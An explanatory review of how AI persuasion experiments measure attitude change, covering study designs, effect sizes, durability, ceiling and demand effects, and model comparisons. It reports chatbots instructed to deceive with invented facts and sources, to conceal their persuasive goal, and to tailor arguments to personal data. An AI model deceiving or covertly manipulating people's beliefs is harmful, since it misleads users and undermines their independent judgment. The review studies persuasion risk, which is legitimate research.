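# Outcome Measures and Durability of Attitude Change in AI Persuasion Studies

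## How chatbot persuasion experiments measure a change of mind

Researchers who study AI persuasion test whether talking with a chatbot changes what people think or do. The chatbots run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to reply in ordinary language. The concern behind this research is that a system that can hold millions of conversations at once could move public opinion even if each conversation moves one person only a little. In a typical experiment, the researchers tell the chatbot to argue for a position, such as that the government should raise a certain tax or that a conspiracy theory is false. In most of the experiments, a participant rates how much they agree with a statement, talks with the chatbot, and rates the statement again a few minutes later.

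### The standard design

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used a nearly textbook version of this design with 76,977 UK adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant first rated their agreement with a series of political opinion statements on a 0–100 scale. The researchers then randomly assigned some participants to a treatment group, which talked with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to persuade them of a predetermined stance. They had to complete at least two turns and could continue for up to ten. They averaged seven turns and nine minutes, although they would have been paid the same for stopping after two. They then rated the statements again.

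The control group goes through the same steps without the persuasion. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), for example, participants had a one-in-four chance of being assigned to a control group that chatted with the AI about travel. With this kind of control, every group spends the same amount of time, uses a chatbot and answers the same question twice.

Experiments need a control group even when the first rating provides a baseline, because ratings can change on their own. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) estimates that about 25% of respondents give a different answer when asked the same question twice, even when nothing relevant has changed in between. Much of this variation cancels out in an average, but not always. If researchers admit only people who strongly believe a claim, they will include some whose first rating was unusually high for them, and the group's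 average will fall at the second rating whatever the chatbot does. News events or second thoughts can also shift everyone's ratings in the same direction. Random assignment makes the treatment and control groups alike except for chance differences, so subtracting the control group's result removes the drift they share.

In practice researchers usually do the subtraction with a regression:

second rating = a + b × treated + c × first rating + error

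Here "treated" is 1 for people in the treatment group and 0 for controls, and b is the immediate effect. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, used a version of this equation. In its control group the two ratings correlated at 0.94, so the first rating accounted for about 88% of the variation in the second (0.94 squared). Accounting for that much of the variation makes even a small effect detectable.

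Survey researchers long avoided asking for people's opinions before treatment, for fear that people would stick to their first answer or guess the purpose of the study. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, tested this in six studies and found that asking both before and after treatment tends to give the same results with much greater precision. A study needs about 1,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a smallish effect if it collects only a final rating, but 200 to 600 if it collects both. The two-rating design has spread quickly since, though Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, still describe a single rating after treatment as the default in political science.

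A larger test gave more reason for concern about bias. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran six classic experiments on 13,163 Americans. They found that asking people the same question twice shrank the measured effects by about 20% on average, while roughly halving the standard error (the statistical uncertainty around an estimate). In an exploratory analysis, nearly all the shrinkage came from people who could correctly say whether their answer had changed, which suggests that they wanted to look consistent. Chatbot experiments with two ratings may therefore understate persuasion somewhat, but none of the six treatments was a conversation, so the 20% figure is not a suitable correction factor.

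### Points, standard deviations and percentage points

Effects on a 0–100 agreement scale are measured in points. A 10-point effect is an average change, so everyone may have moved by 10 points, or one person in five by 50 and the rest not at all. It does not mean that 10% of people changed sides. Hackenburg and colleagues call these units percentage points, which makes that misreading easy. The term fits shares of people or money better, as when the share of participants who sign a petition rises by 5 percentage points, from 20% to 25%.

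To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely the answers spread. A 10-point shift on a 0–100 scale with an SD of 25 is an effect of 0.4 SD, and so is a 0.6-point shift on a 1–7 scale with an SD of 1.5. The result also depends on who is in the sample. If participants mostly agree with one another and the SD is 15, the same 10-point shift is an effect of 0.67 SD, so the chatbot looks more persuasive even though it changed answers by the same amount.

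### Follow-up waves and the retained share

Some experiments add a follow-up wave, in which participants answer the same questions again days or months later. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), for instance, participants in the policy studies again answered the same three attitude questions for each issue they had discussed.

| Average rating | Before | Just after | At follow-up |
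|---|---|---|---|
| Persuaded group | 50 | 62 | 55 |
| Control group | 50 | 52 | 52 |
| Difference | 0 | 10 | 3 |

The immediate effect is 10 points and the effect at follow-up is 3. The retained share is the second figure divided by the first:

retained share = effect at follow-up ÷ immediate effect = (55 − 52) ÷ (62 − 52) = 30%

An analyst who looked only at the persuaded group would see a gain of 12 points, of which 5 remained, and would report that 42% of the effect lasted. This figure is too high because it counts the control group's 2-point gain as persuasion at both measurements. The error grows as the real effect fades. If the persuasion had worn off completely, the persuaded group would stand at 52, level with the controls, but the same calculation would still give 2 out of 12, or 17%.

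Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, applied the same formula to survey experiments from before the chatbot era. He preferred it to the common practice of testing whether the later effect is still statistically significant, and one of the studies he reviewed shows why. An effect of 0.71 on a seven-point scale fell to 0.41 after ten days, by which time about half the sample had dropped out. The later estimate was not significantly different from either zero or 0.71. Concluding that the effect "did not persist" would therefore be a mistake, because the smaller sample made the estimate too imprecise to show whether it had.

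The retained share is unreliable when the immediate effect is close to zero, because dividing by such a small number can produce extreme values. It is also a ratio of averages, so it doesn't show how individuals changed. If half of a group changes its mind at once and later changes back, while the other half makes an equal change only later, the retained share is 100% even though nobody kept the original change.

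### What can distort the ratings

A demand effect is a change in answers that arises because participants guess what the researchers hope to find. Chatbot experiments are vulnerable to it because participants answer the same question again right after spending nine minutes hearing one side of the issue. Comparing them with a control group doesn't remove the effect, since people who chatted about travel have no comparable hint to act on. Demand effects could also be mistaken for forgetting. Coppock mentions the hypothesis that participants feel pressure to please immediately after treatment but not some time later, in which case the apparent fading of persuasion would come from the loss of that pressure.

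The scale's upper limit causes ceiling effects. A person who starts at 95 out of 100 can move up by at most 5 points, so a strong persuader will look weak when results are averaged over many such people. The same thing happens at the bottom of the scale when the chatbot argues against a statement. For this reason, Hackenburg and colleagues chose ten issues with moderate public support for the first set of conversations in their project.

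Attrition, the loss of participants during a study, does little harm if it affects both groups alike, but it biases the comparison when persuasion itself affects who leaves. If people annoyed by the chatbot quit, those who remain will be more persuadable. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants between assignment and the second rating. There was some sign that the losses differed between conditions, so they reran their analyses assuming that the missing people had not changed their minds, and the key findings held. Follow-up waves usually lose far more people. Coppock's remedy is to compute the immediate effect only among those who later return, so that the immediate and later effects in the ratio describe the same people, but this still assumes that the treatment did not influence who came back.

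### From opinions to actions

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, says researchers treat a change of attitude as strong evidence of persuasion. Whether it is strong evidence depends on the question being studied. Agreement ratings are the lowest level of outcome, followed by stated intentions, such as a plan to vote or donate, then easy actions, such as signing an online petition, and finally more demanding actions, such as giving away money one could have kept, voting or getting vaccinated. Both kinds of action count as behavioural outcomes. The seven studies pooled in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) recorded attitudes, intentions and behaviour, on scales of 5, 7 or 101 points or as a yes or no. The paper cautions that such measures may differ in how close they come to actual behaviour.

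Measuring behaviour, such as signing a petition, demands more of participants who only want to please the researchers, but it also makes change harder to measure. People can rate a statement before and after a conversation, but they can hardly sign the same petition twice, so studies of behaviour often lack a first measurement and are less precise as a result.

A change in attitude does not guarantee a change in behavior, so experiments meant to learn about behavior have to measure it directly. A person whose support for a proposal rises from 30 to 40 on a 100-point scale still opposes it and has no reason to sign a petition for it. Another person, whose support was 90 all along, may sign because the conversation reminded them of the issue, even though their opinion did not change.

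### How long persuasion lasts without AI

Political scientists were measuring how persuasion fades well before chatbots, and the effects of advertising fade quickly. For *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads* (2011), Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues worked with Texas governor Rick Perry's 2006 re-election campaign, which let them randomise when and how heavily its advertisements ran in different media markets. About 1,000 voters a day answered a short telephone poll. *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, reports that Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points higher on average in weeks when the television ads aired. The effect on opinion a week later was −0.17, effectively zero.

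In *How Quickly We Forget*, Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013) matched advertising volumes to polls from the 2000 presidential election and estimated that an advertisement lost half its effect in about four days. This estimate ranged from two to eleven days, depending on the assumed shape of the decay curve. A small part of the effect lasted at least six weeks. In races for governor and Congress, the half-life was only one or two days. The advertisements were not randomised, so the estimates rely on statistical controls. Still, Hill and colleagues found the same short-lived effects in county vote totals, so brief persuasion can matter if it comes just before the decision.

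The effects of written arguments last longer. Across 18 survey experiments, Coppock found that an average of 44% of the effect remained after ten days. Treatments he expected to last, mostly because they supplied new information, kept 58% of their effect, while those he expected to fade, which mainly brought familiar considerations to mind, kept 18%. In one of the experiments, which used newspaper opinion pieces, 52% of the effect remained after ten days and 50% after thirty. Such a steep early drop followed by a plateau makes it hard to extrapolate from a single follow-up. Effects do not always level off, however. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, a five-wave study of messages about climate change, reported durability one week after treatment of 32% for people who saw one message and 83% for those who saw three. After eight weeks, only 6–8% of individuals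 remained persuaded in either case.

The closest precedent for a chatbot conversation is probably canvassing, which also involves one person, one persuader and about ten minutes of talk. Broockman and Kalla (2016) studied door-to-door canvassing in Miami that aimed to reduce prejudice against transgender people. They recruited 1,825 voters for an apparently unrelated online survey, then randomly assigned each household to a conversation about transgender people or one about recycling. Only 501 people came to the door. Comparing everyone assigned would have measured the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of being assigned to a treatment whether or not one receives it. The majority who never met a canvasser would have diluted that effect. Because canvassers also visited the recycling group, Broockman and Kalla knew who in each group had come to the door and could compare only those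 people.

To reduce demand effects, the researchers presented the later surveys as a general university opinion poll and hid the relevant questions among dozens of others. Of the 501 participants, 429 answered after three days and 385 after three months. The conversations raised warmth towards transgender people by about 10 points on a "feeling thermometer", a 0–100 rating of how warmly a person feels towards a group. The treatment group remained more accepting in every wave up to three months.

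The groups' opinions on a law against discrimination did not differ after three days or three weeks. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group did not know the word "transgender", so they defined it in the question from the six-week survey onwards. The groups then differed by 0.36 points on a scale from −3 to +3, and by 0.30 points at three months.

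## Agreement scales and ceiling effects in the first model comparisons

Two experiments that first appeared in March and April 2024 led to widely reported claims that one company's best model wrote arguments as persuasive as people's and that GPT-4 beat human debaters 64% of the time. Both experiments measured opinions in a single sitting, on a scale with only seven points in one and five in the other. The apparent size of their effects depends a good deal on which topics the researchers picked and how they turned ratings into a result.

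### Anthropic's test of written arguments

Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* in April 2024 to test whether newer and larger models write more persuasive arguments. The researchers picked 28 topics on which they expected few people to have settled views, such as the ethics of space exploration, and wrote a supporting and an opposing claim for each, 56 in all. Three people wrote an argument of about 250 words for every claim, with a bonus for the most persuasive author. Five of Anthropic's Claude models wrote arguments of the same length under four instructions: make a compelling case, write as an expert persuader, reason logically, or deceive, with freedom to invent facts and sources.

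Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 (completely oppose) to 7 (completely support), read one argument in its favour, and then rated their support again. The persuasiveness score is the second rating minus the first, averaged over three readers per argument and then over all the arguments from the same source. The study had 3,832 participants.

As a control, some participants read arguments by Claude 2 against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. Their ratings barely moved, and Anthropic concluded that the control had worked as expected. But this is a weak test, because people who know the freezing point of water will give the same answer twice, even if their answers vary on questions they have never thought about. Participants eager to please the researchers may also be unwilling to deny a plain fact. A better control would have had a group rate the same 56 claims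 twice, with an unrelated text in between. Comparisons between models are more reliable, because all the models argued for the same claims and any drift in ratings would affect them all.

Among both the small, fast models and the large ones, each new generation scored higher than the last. The human arguments scored highest of all, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, then the company's most capable model, was not statistically significant. Axios' *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans* (2024) reported this as equality, which is a stronger claim. With 56 claims, four instructions and three readers per argument, each model's score rests on about 672 readings, and the human score on 504. If individual changes had an SD of one step, a true gap of 0.1 steps would usually not have reached significance. Such a gap could be a sizeable part of the whole effect, since most readers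 moved up by one step or not at all.

Anthropic listed many limitations of its own study. Participants may have exaggerated their shifts to seem persuadable, or stayed close to their first rating because it anchored them. The human writers were not experts, each reader saw a single argument instead of having a conversation, and the researchers did not measure later opinions or behaviour. They also tried using models in place of human readers, but the models' scores correlated poorly with human judgments.

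Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, count 3,939 records in the data Anthropic released, each with a claim, an argument and a reader's two ratings. In another reanalysis, *Persuasion Index*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 97% of readers who began at the strongest agreement (7) did not change their rating, and neither did 74.4% of those who began at the strongest disagreement (1). Gong and colleagues attribute these figures to ceiling and floor effects, but that explanation only really fits the first. Every argument defended its claim, so readers who started at 7 could not rate the claim any higher, but most readers who started at 1 stayed there even though they could have moved up by as many as six points.

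### GPT-4 as a debate opponent

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) replaced the single written argument with a live debate. They recruited 900 Americans through Prolific and ran 600 debates between a participant and either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and the researchers instructed GPT-4 to tailor its arguments to this information.

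Participants had one minute to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed with a proposition, for example that students should have to wear school uniforms. They then learned which side they had to argue, which the researchers had picked at random. They wrote an opening argument (four minutes), a rebuttal (three) and a conclusion (three), then rated the proposition again. The researchers flipped the ratings of everyone who had argued in favour, changing a rating A to 6 − A, so that a higher number always means more agreement with the opponent.

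The experiment's baseline was a debate between two people, and it had no control conversation. It can therefore show whether GPT-4 did better than a human opponent, but not how much either changed people's views compared with no debate.

Participants who debated the personalised GPT-4 had 81.2% higher odds of ending up in greater agreement with their opponent than participants who debated a person (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Without personal information, GPT-4's advantage was 21.9% higher odds, which is compatible with no advantage. The article originally reported that personalised GPT-4 also beat plain GPT-4 (P = 0.04), but Salvi and colleagues withdrew that finding in an *Author Correction* (September 2026) because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is 48.7% higher odds (interval −2.9% to +127.6%, P = 0.07), so the experiment does not establish that personal information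 made GPT-4 more persuasive.

Many of the human debaters had to defend a position they did not hold, which may have handicapped them. When Salvi and colleagues kept only opponents who argued for their own view, personalised GPT-4 still had an advantage, but the estimate became very imprecise. About three quarters of the people who debated GPT-4 recognised it as an AI. Participants who believed they were facing an AI moved further towards their opponent's position, perhaps because it is easier to concede when no person wins. Adjusting for this belief reduced the main effect slightly, from 81.2% to 70.2%.

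### From odds to scale steps

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 30% chance means odds of 0.3 ÷ 0.7 = 0.43. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 0.78, which is a chance of 44%. The chance has grown by 14 percentage points, or a little under half. DailyAI, a news site, misread the preprint's odds figure as a probability when it wrote that GPT-4 was "81.7% more likely" to convince its opponent.

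The 64% figure restates the same result, since 1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) = 64.4%. It is the chance that GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human, given that they were not equally persuasive. Scimex's press summary, *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?*, leaves out that condition, which matters on a five-point scale, where ties can easily occur. If 40% of comparisons were ties, GPT-4 would be more persuasive in 39% of all comparisons and the human in 21%.

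Salvi and colleagues used odds because the distance between "disagree" and "neutral" may not equal the distance between "agree" and "strongly agree". Their model estimates the odds that the final rating is above 1, above 2, above 3 and above 4, and assumes that GPT-4 multiplies all four odds by the same factor. The table applies this factor, 1.812, to an invented group of people who all started at 2.

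| Final rating | After debating a person | After debating personalised GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 70% | 81% |
| Above 2 | 30% | 44% |
| Above 3 | 12% | 20% |
| Above 4 | 3% | 5% |
| Average rating | 2.15 | 2.50 |

The average rises by 0.35 steps. This is close to the 0.36 steps (interval 0.12 to 0.60) that Salvi and colleagues found when they ran an ordinary linear regression on the real data. A 1–5 scale is four steps wide, so 0.36 steps corresponds to 9 points on a 0–100 scale. But in a group where 98% end above 1, 3% above 2, 1% above 3 and nobody above 4, the same odds ratio of 1.812 raises the average by only 0.04 steps. A reader can't tell from an odds ratio how far the average moved without knowing how the answers were spread.

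The effect also looks smaller in raw averages than in odds. In the preprint *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), people who debated another person moved an average of 0.22 steps away from their opponent's position, while those who debated the personalised GPT-4 moved 0.14 steps towards its position. More than half of the 0.36-step difference therefore comes from people moving away from their human opponents. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants partly persuaded themselves by writing out their own case before reading the other side's. The 0.14-step move towards GPT-4's position is equivalent to 3.5 points on a 100-point scale.

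### Topics and coarse scales

Anthropic avoided polarised issues. Salvi and colleagues started with 60 propositions and dropped the 10 on which opinion was most one-sided and the 20 that were hardest to debate. These choices are sensible for an experiment that depends on opinions changing, but they limit the findings to topics of that kind.

*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the choice of issue can matter. In this larger experiment, 25,982 Americans gave their opinion on one of ten policy issues, most of them after reading a short message by one of 24 models. A model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points. The effect varied between issues with an SD of 2.32 points, so an easy issue might give about 10 points and a hard one about 1. Models of equal size differed much less, with an SD of 0.98. Two studies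 that use different issues can therefore produce different estimates of how persuasive AI is, even if they test the same model.

Salvi and colleagues tried to examine this by grouping their topics by how strongly a separate sample felt about them. GPT-4's advantage was no longer significant for the topics with the strongest opinions. But that estimate, from a third of the data, was still 64.2% higher odds, and its interval easily included the overall figure of 81.2%, so it is too imprecise to show that strong opinions resist persuasion. The groups also corresponded poorly to how strongly the participants themselves felt.

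The number of answers on the scale also affects how well it registers small shifts. One step is worth 25 points out of 100 on a 1–5 scale and about 17 on a 1–7 scale, so a person whose view shifts by 8 points will often tick the same box again. In a large sample this mostly evens out, because other people are close to a boundary and move a whole step for the same 8 points. Coarse scales therefore mainly add noise and ties, except at the ends. If people choose the nearest answer, everyone from about 88 points upwards ticks the top box of a 1–5 scale and appears to have no room to move up.

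### How a ceiling narrows the gap between two persuaders

Suppose one persuader moves people by 12 points and another by 6, but 30% of the sample start only 5 points from the top of the scale.

| | 70% with enough room | 30% with 5 points of room | Measured average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger persuader | 12 | 5 | 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 5 = 9.9 |
| Weaker persuader | 6 | 5 | 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 = 5.7 |
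| Gap | 6 | 0 | 4.2 |

The ceiling lowers the stronger persuader's measured average effect by 2.1 points and the weaker one's by only 0.3. Both persuaders would have moved the 30% of people near the ceiling past the top of the scale, so their measured effects on that group are the same. Whenever this happens, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the share of people who are not near the ceiling. If only 40% of people were not near the ceiling, the 6-point gap would measure as 2.4 points, and researchers running a small experiment could easily miss it and report that the two persuaders were equally good.

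A control group can't correct for attitude change that the scale couldn't record. The problem is worst in the comparison that attracted the most attention in Anthropic's study, between the two strongest sources of arguments. A ceiling can also make some people look harder to persuade than others. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI's advantage was smaller among people who already agreed, as one would expect from a ceiling effect. A yes-or-no outcome also has a ceiling if most people would say yes anyway, so researchers who asked participants to sign real petitions checked for one.

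### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy for ceiling effects is to have the AI argue against whatever the participant already thinks, so that everyone has at least half the scale to move across. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) did this with a slider that allowed only 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. With no neutral answer, every participant had a side for the AI to oppose. However, this forces undecided people to pick a side, and the smallest change anyone can report is 20 points. Extreme first answers also tend to drift back toward the middle without any persuasion, which is the same direction the AI argues, so the control group's change must also be scored as movement away from each person's initial side.

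Having chatbots argue against participants' prior views also makes it harder to compare the two directions of persuasion. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) also used this design in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, and found much larger effects when the chatbot argued for a liberal policy than when it argued against one. They point out that different people heard the two sides. The opponents of a policy may have been easier to move than its supporters.

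Finer scales and averages over several questions reduce ties and noise, and people who choose the top answer on one question may choose a lower one on another. But the extra questions make the survey longer, and a person whose true score is 100 still can't go higher.

Some researchers correct for ceiling effects by dividing each change by the distance left to the end of the scale. One of the automated tests that Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) compare in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* does this. On a 100-point scale, a move from 40 to 70 then scores 0.5 and a move from 98 to 100 scores 1, so trivial changes near the end of the scale can dominate the average. Gong and colleagues instead removed everyone who started at either extreme and counted a reader as persuaded only if the rating rose by more than one step. This limits the sample to people who had room to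 move in either direction, but the result no longer describes the whole population, and the one-step rises in Anthropic's data count as failures.

Researchers can also count how many people cross the midpoint. Chen and colleagues asked for agreement on a five-step scale and then recoded the answers as support or no support, which gives an easily understood result in percentage points. However, a move from strong opposition to indifference doesn't affect this result, while a move from indifference to mild support counts in full. The recoding can also change how the models rank. On the minimum wage, xAI's Grok 4 was the least persuasive of four models on the full scale but scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the recoded one, 12.7 to 11.7 percentage points. Each figure had a standard error of 1.1, so the two results were too close to tell the models apart.

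### What newer experiments found about the models

Anthropic had found that newer and more capable models were more persuasive. The 2024 experiment with 24 models partly supports this, but the returns to size diminished sharply. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a tenfold increase in a model's size adds about 3 points. Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), although it was probably dozens of times larger. Most of the larger models' advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether a message was coherent and on topic, which the best models' messages already were every time. They expected the persuasiveness of short written messages to level off soon.

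Conversations with later models left more room for improvement. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 issues in 2025 and found that extra training for persuasion raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. Both had a larger effect than model size or personalisation.

Chen and colleagues tested seven newer models on 19,145 people in August and November 2025. In the first study, chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a real advocacy video. An earlier study by an overlapping team had found no clear difference between AI and human persuasion. The newer comparison was uneven in length, since the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds and the typical conversation had seven turns.

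In the second study, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect (18.7 percentage points), followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 (15.6), Google's Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). This ranking depends on the instructions. When the researchers simply told the models to persuade, GPT-5 reached 20.4 and Claude 17.4. When told to rely on information, GPT-5 fell to 11.0 and Claude rose to 20.3.

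Automated tests, which use other models in place of people, disagree even more. In 2026, Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine of these tests on the same fifteen models. The rankings correlated at only 0.25 on average, and seven different models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another. The rankings differ partly because some models refuse manipulative tasks, and a refusal counts as zero persuasion. When the researchers left refusals out, the rankings agreed somewhat better, but still weakly.

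## Tests of whether participants tell researchers what they want to hear

A participant who moves from 50 to 60 on an agreement scale may have changed their mind, or may be giving the answer they think the researchers want. The purpose of chatbot studies is easy to guess because participants rate the same statement before and after hearing one side of it. The wording of the instructions can also hint at the purpose. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), a small experiment about government spending, the researchers asked participants after the chat "to reassess your opinion". Participants are also paid, and Mummolo and Peterson (2018) point out in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* that online workers need researchers to approve their work, which may make them attentive to what the researchers expect.

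Demand effects inflate a measured effect only when participants guess the study's purpose, know which answer would help the researchers, and want to help. Some participants don't care what the researchers hope to find. A few would rather defy them, and their answers can shrink the measured effect.

### Revealing the hypothesis

Mummolo and Peterson tested for demand effects by repeating five well-known survey experiments with more than 12,000 respondents and telling some of them the expected result. In one experiment, people read about a country developing nuclear weapons, which was randomly described as a democracy or not, and said whether they would support using force against it. In another, people chose between news stories from outlets with different political leanings.

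Before each experiment, some respondents learned nothing about its purpose, while others read a hint or a full statement of the hypothesis. In three of the five surveys, a further group read the full statement and could earn a $0.25 bonus if their answers supported it. Mummolo and Peterson then calculated how much the extra information changed the result:

distortion = (treated − control, hypothesis revealed) − (treated − control, hypothesis not revealed)

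If a treatment moves uninformed people by 10 points and informed people by 13, the distortion is 3 points.

Revealing the hypothesis alone did not increase the effects. The bonus increased them only among respondents on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. On that platform, the effect grew by 14 percentage points in the nuclear weapons experiment and by 5 points in an experiment about welfare, though the second increase was only borderline significant. The bonus did not increase the effects among respondents from the survey company Qualtrics, who seemed less attentive. Evidently, some people can give the answers researchers want if they know what those answers are and have a reason to give them.

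Some respondents may have guessed the hypothesis without being told, in which case the uninformed group's answers would already include a demand effect. To check this, Mummolo and Peterson looked at people who took part in two experiments. Those who had correctly guessed the purpose of the first showed an effect in the second that was larger by 6 points out of 100, though the standard error was 4. About 38% of people had guessed correctly, so even if the whole difference was real and came from compliance, it would inflate the average effect by only 2 or 3 points.

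These results are reassuring about ordinary surveys but less so about chatbot studies. In the first survey, telling respondents the full hypothesis raised the share who could later pick it from a list by only 14 to 19 percentage points. If those extra people had inflated their answers by 10 points, the average would have risen by less than 2, which is easy to miss. Respondents also saw only one version of the text, so to help the researchers they had to imagine what other people were reading. A participant in a chatbot study knows their own first rating and can help just by moving it in the direction the chatbot argued.

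*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2025) also found no demand effect among 2,254 people on Prolific, where many chatbot studies recruit. The researchers told a random group of participants the hypothesis in each of three experiments: a game about sharing money, a moral dilemma, and an intervention on attitudes towards groups. Participants' beliefs about the hypothesis shifted, which shows they took the information in, but their answers did not detectably change. The attitude intervention is the most similar of the three to a persuasive conversation.

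Other studies have found that people respond to such hints. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 results from 52 studies that deliberately varied these hints. On average, responses shifted towards the hypothesis by 0.21 SD (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31). On a 0–100 scale with an SD of 25, that is about 5 points, half the size of a 10-point chatbot effect. But the results varied so widely that a new study could plausibly find anything from a shift of 0.89 SD towards the hypothesis to one of 0.46 SD away from it.

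Demand is also a bigger concern for small effects than for large ones. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tested whether an "ill-intentioned" researcher could manufacture findings by strongly pressuring participants in opposite directions. The pressure did not remove or reverse any real difference, but in larger online samples it created differences where none existed. By the same logic, a distortion of 2 or 3 points would be a modest part of a 12-point effect measured just after a conversation, but could account for all of a 3-point effect at a follow-up.

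### The missing test with chatbots

No AI persuasion experiment appears to have deliberately varied what participants believed the researchers wanted, although a method for doing so exists. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2017) did this in economic games with around 19,000 people, to set limits on how they would have behaved without such beliefs.

A chatbot study could use this method by telling one group that the researchers expect people to move towards the chatbot's position and another that they expect people to keep their original views. People in the control conversation would need the same messages. If the measured effect were 13 points in the first group and 9 in the second, the effect without demand would probably be between those figures, provided the hints in an ordinary study are no stronger than these messages. A range of 2 to 20 points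 would be much more worrying.

Without a test for demand effects, researchers have to argue from the design of their studies that participants weren't telling them what they wanted to hear. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), a chatbot experiment, compares conversations with a political ally or opponent who agrees or disagrees with the participant. To bias these comparisons, participants would have had to guess which kind of conversation the researchers expected to reduce polarisation more. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't rule out demand effects, and treats its immediate results as upper bounds on lasting change.

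The argument that politeness toward researchers cancels out is a good one for comparisons between two persuasive chatbots. A participant who talks with one of the 19 models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested doesn't know how the other 18 argue, so politeness would raise the ratings for all of them by roughly the same amount. The argument is much weaker when the control group chatted about travel, because those participants had no hint of what the researchers wanted to hear.

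### Telling participants what the chatbot is trying to do

Three papers from 2026 report experiments similar to the missing test, but the researchers gave participants information about the chatbot rather than about the results the researchers hoped to find.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, ran their test in July with 1,500 UK adults. They chose 60 policy issues on which Hackenburg and colleagues had measured fairly large effects, and gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra the most effective instructions from that earlier study. All participants were told that the chatbot was contacting them on behalf of a campaign that promoted the policy. One group saw no further notice, a second saw a prominent label saying that the chatbot was an AI, and a third saw the same label and a card disclosing that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion.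 The card named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the one to conceal its goal.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no notice, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the disclosure of intent. The label probably made no difference because 98% of people who didn't see it already knew they were talking with an AI. The disclosure reduced the change by 6.8 points compared with no notice (interval 4.4 to 9.2), after adjustment for first ratings.

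*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested warnings about political bias. Its 2,144 American participants each held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 tried to change that belief over three rounds of conversation. The strongest warning indicated that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party's sources, and included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, beside a politician from that party. Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 steps on a 0–4 scale without a warning and by 0.86 steps with the strongest one, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28% (interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view was 34.4% without a warning and 22.1% with the strongest one.

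DiGiuseppe and Robison also guarded against acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey puts forward. Participants first chose between the mistaken belief and the economists' view, then rated how strongly they agreed with their choice. This prevents people from agreeing with every statement, but a participant who wants to please the researchers can still pick the answer the chatbot defended.

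Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, used a more general message. They told participants that language models can make mistakes, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, such warnings reduced the change in ratings by 48.1% (interval 36.8% to 59.5%). In the first experiment, on housing policy, the outcome combined four ratings with a choice of which of two organisations should receive $100.

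The second experiment has the comparison most relevant to demand, between a group that saw only the general warning and a group that was also told which way the chatbot would argue. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5, so knowing the direction in advance made no detectable difference. Both estimates were imprecise, with intervals about 7 points wide. Participants may also have recognised the direction as soon as the chatbot began to argue.

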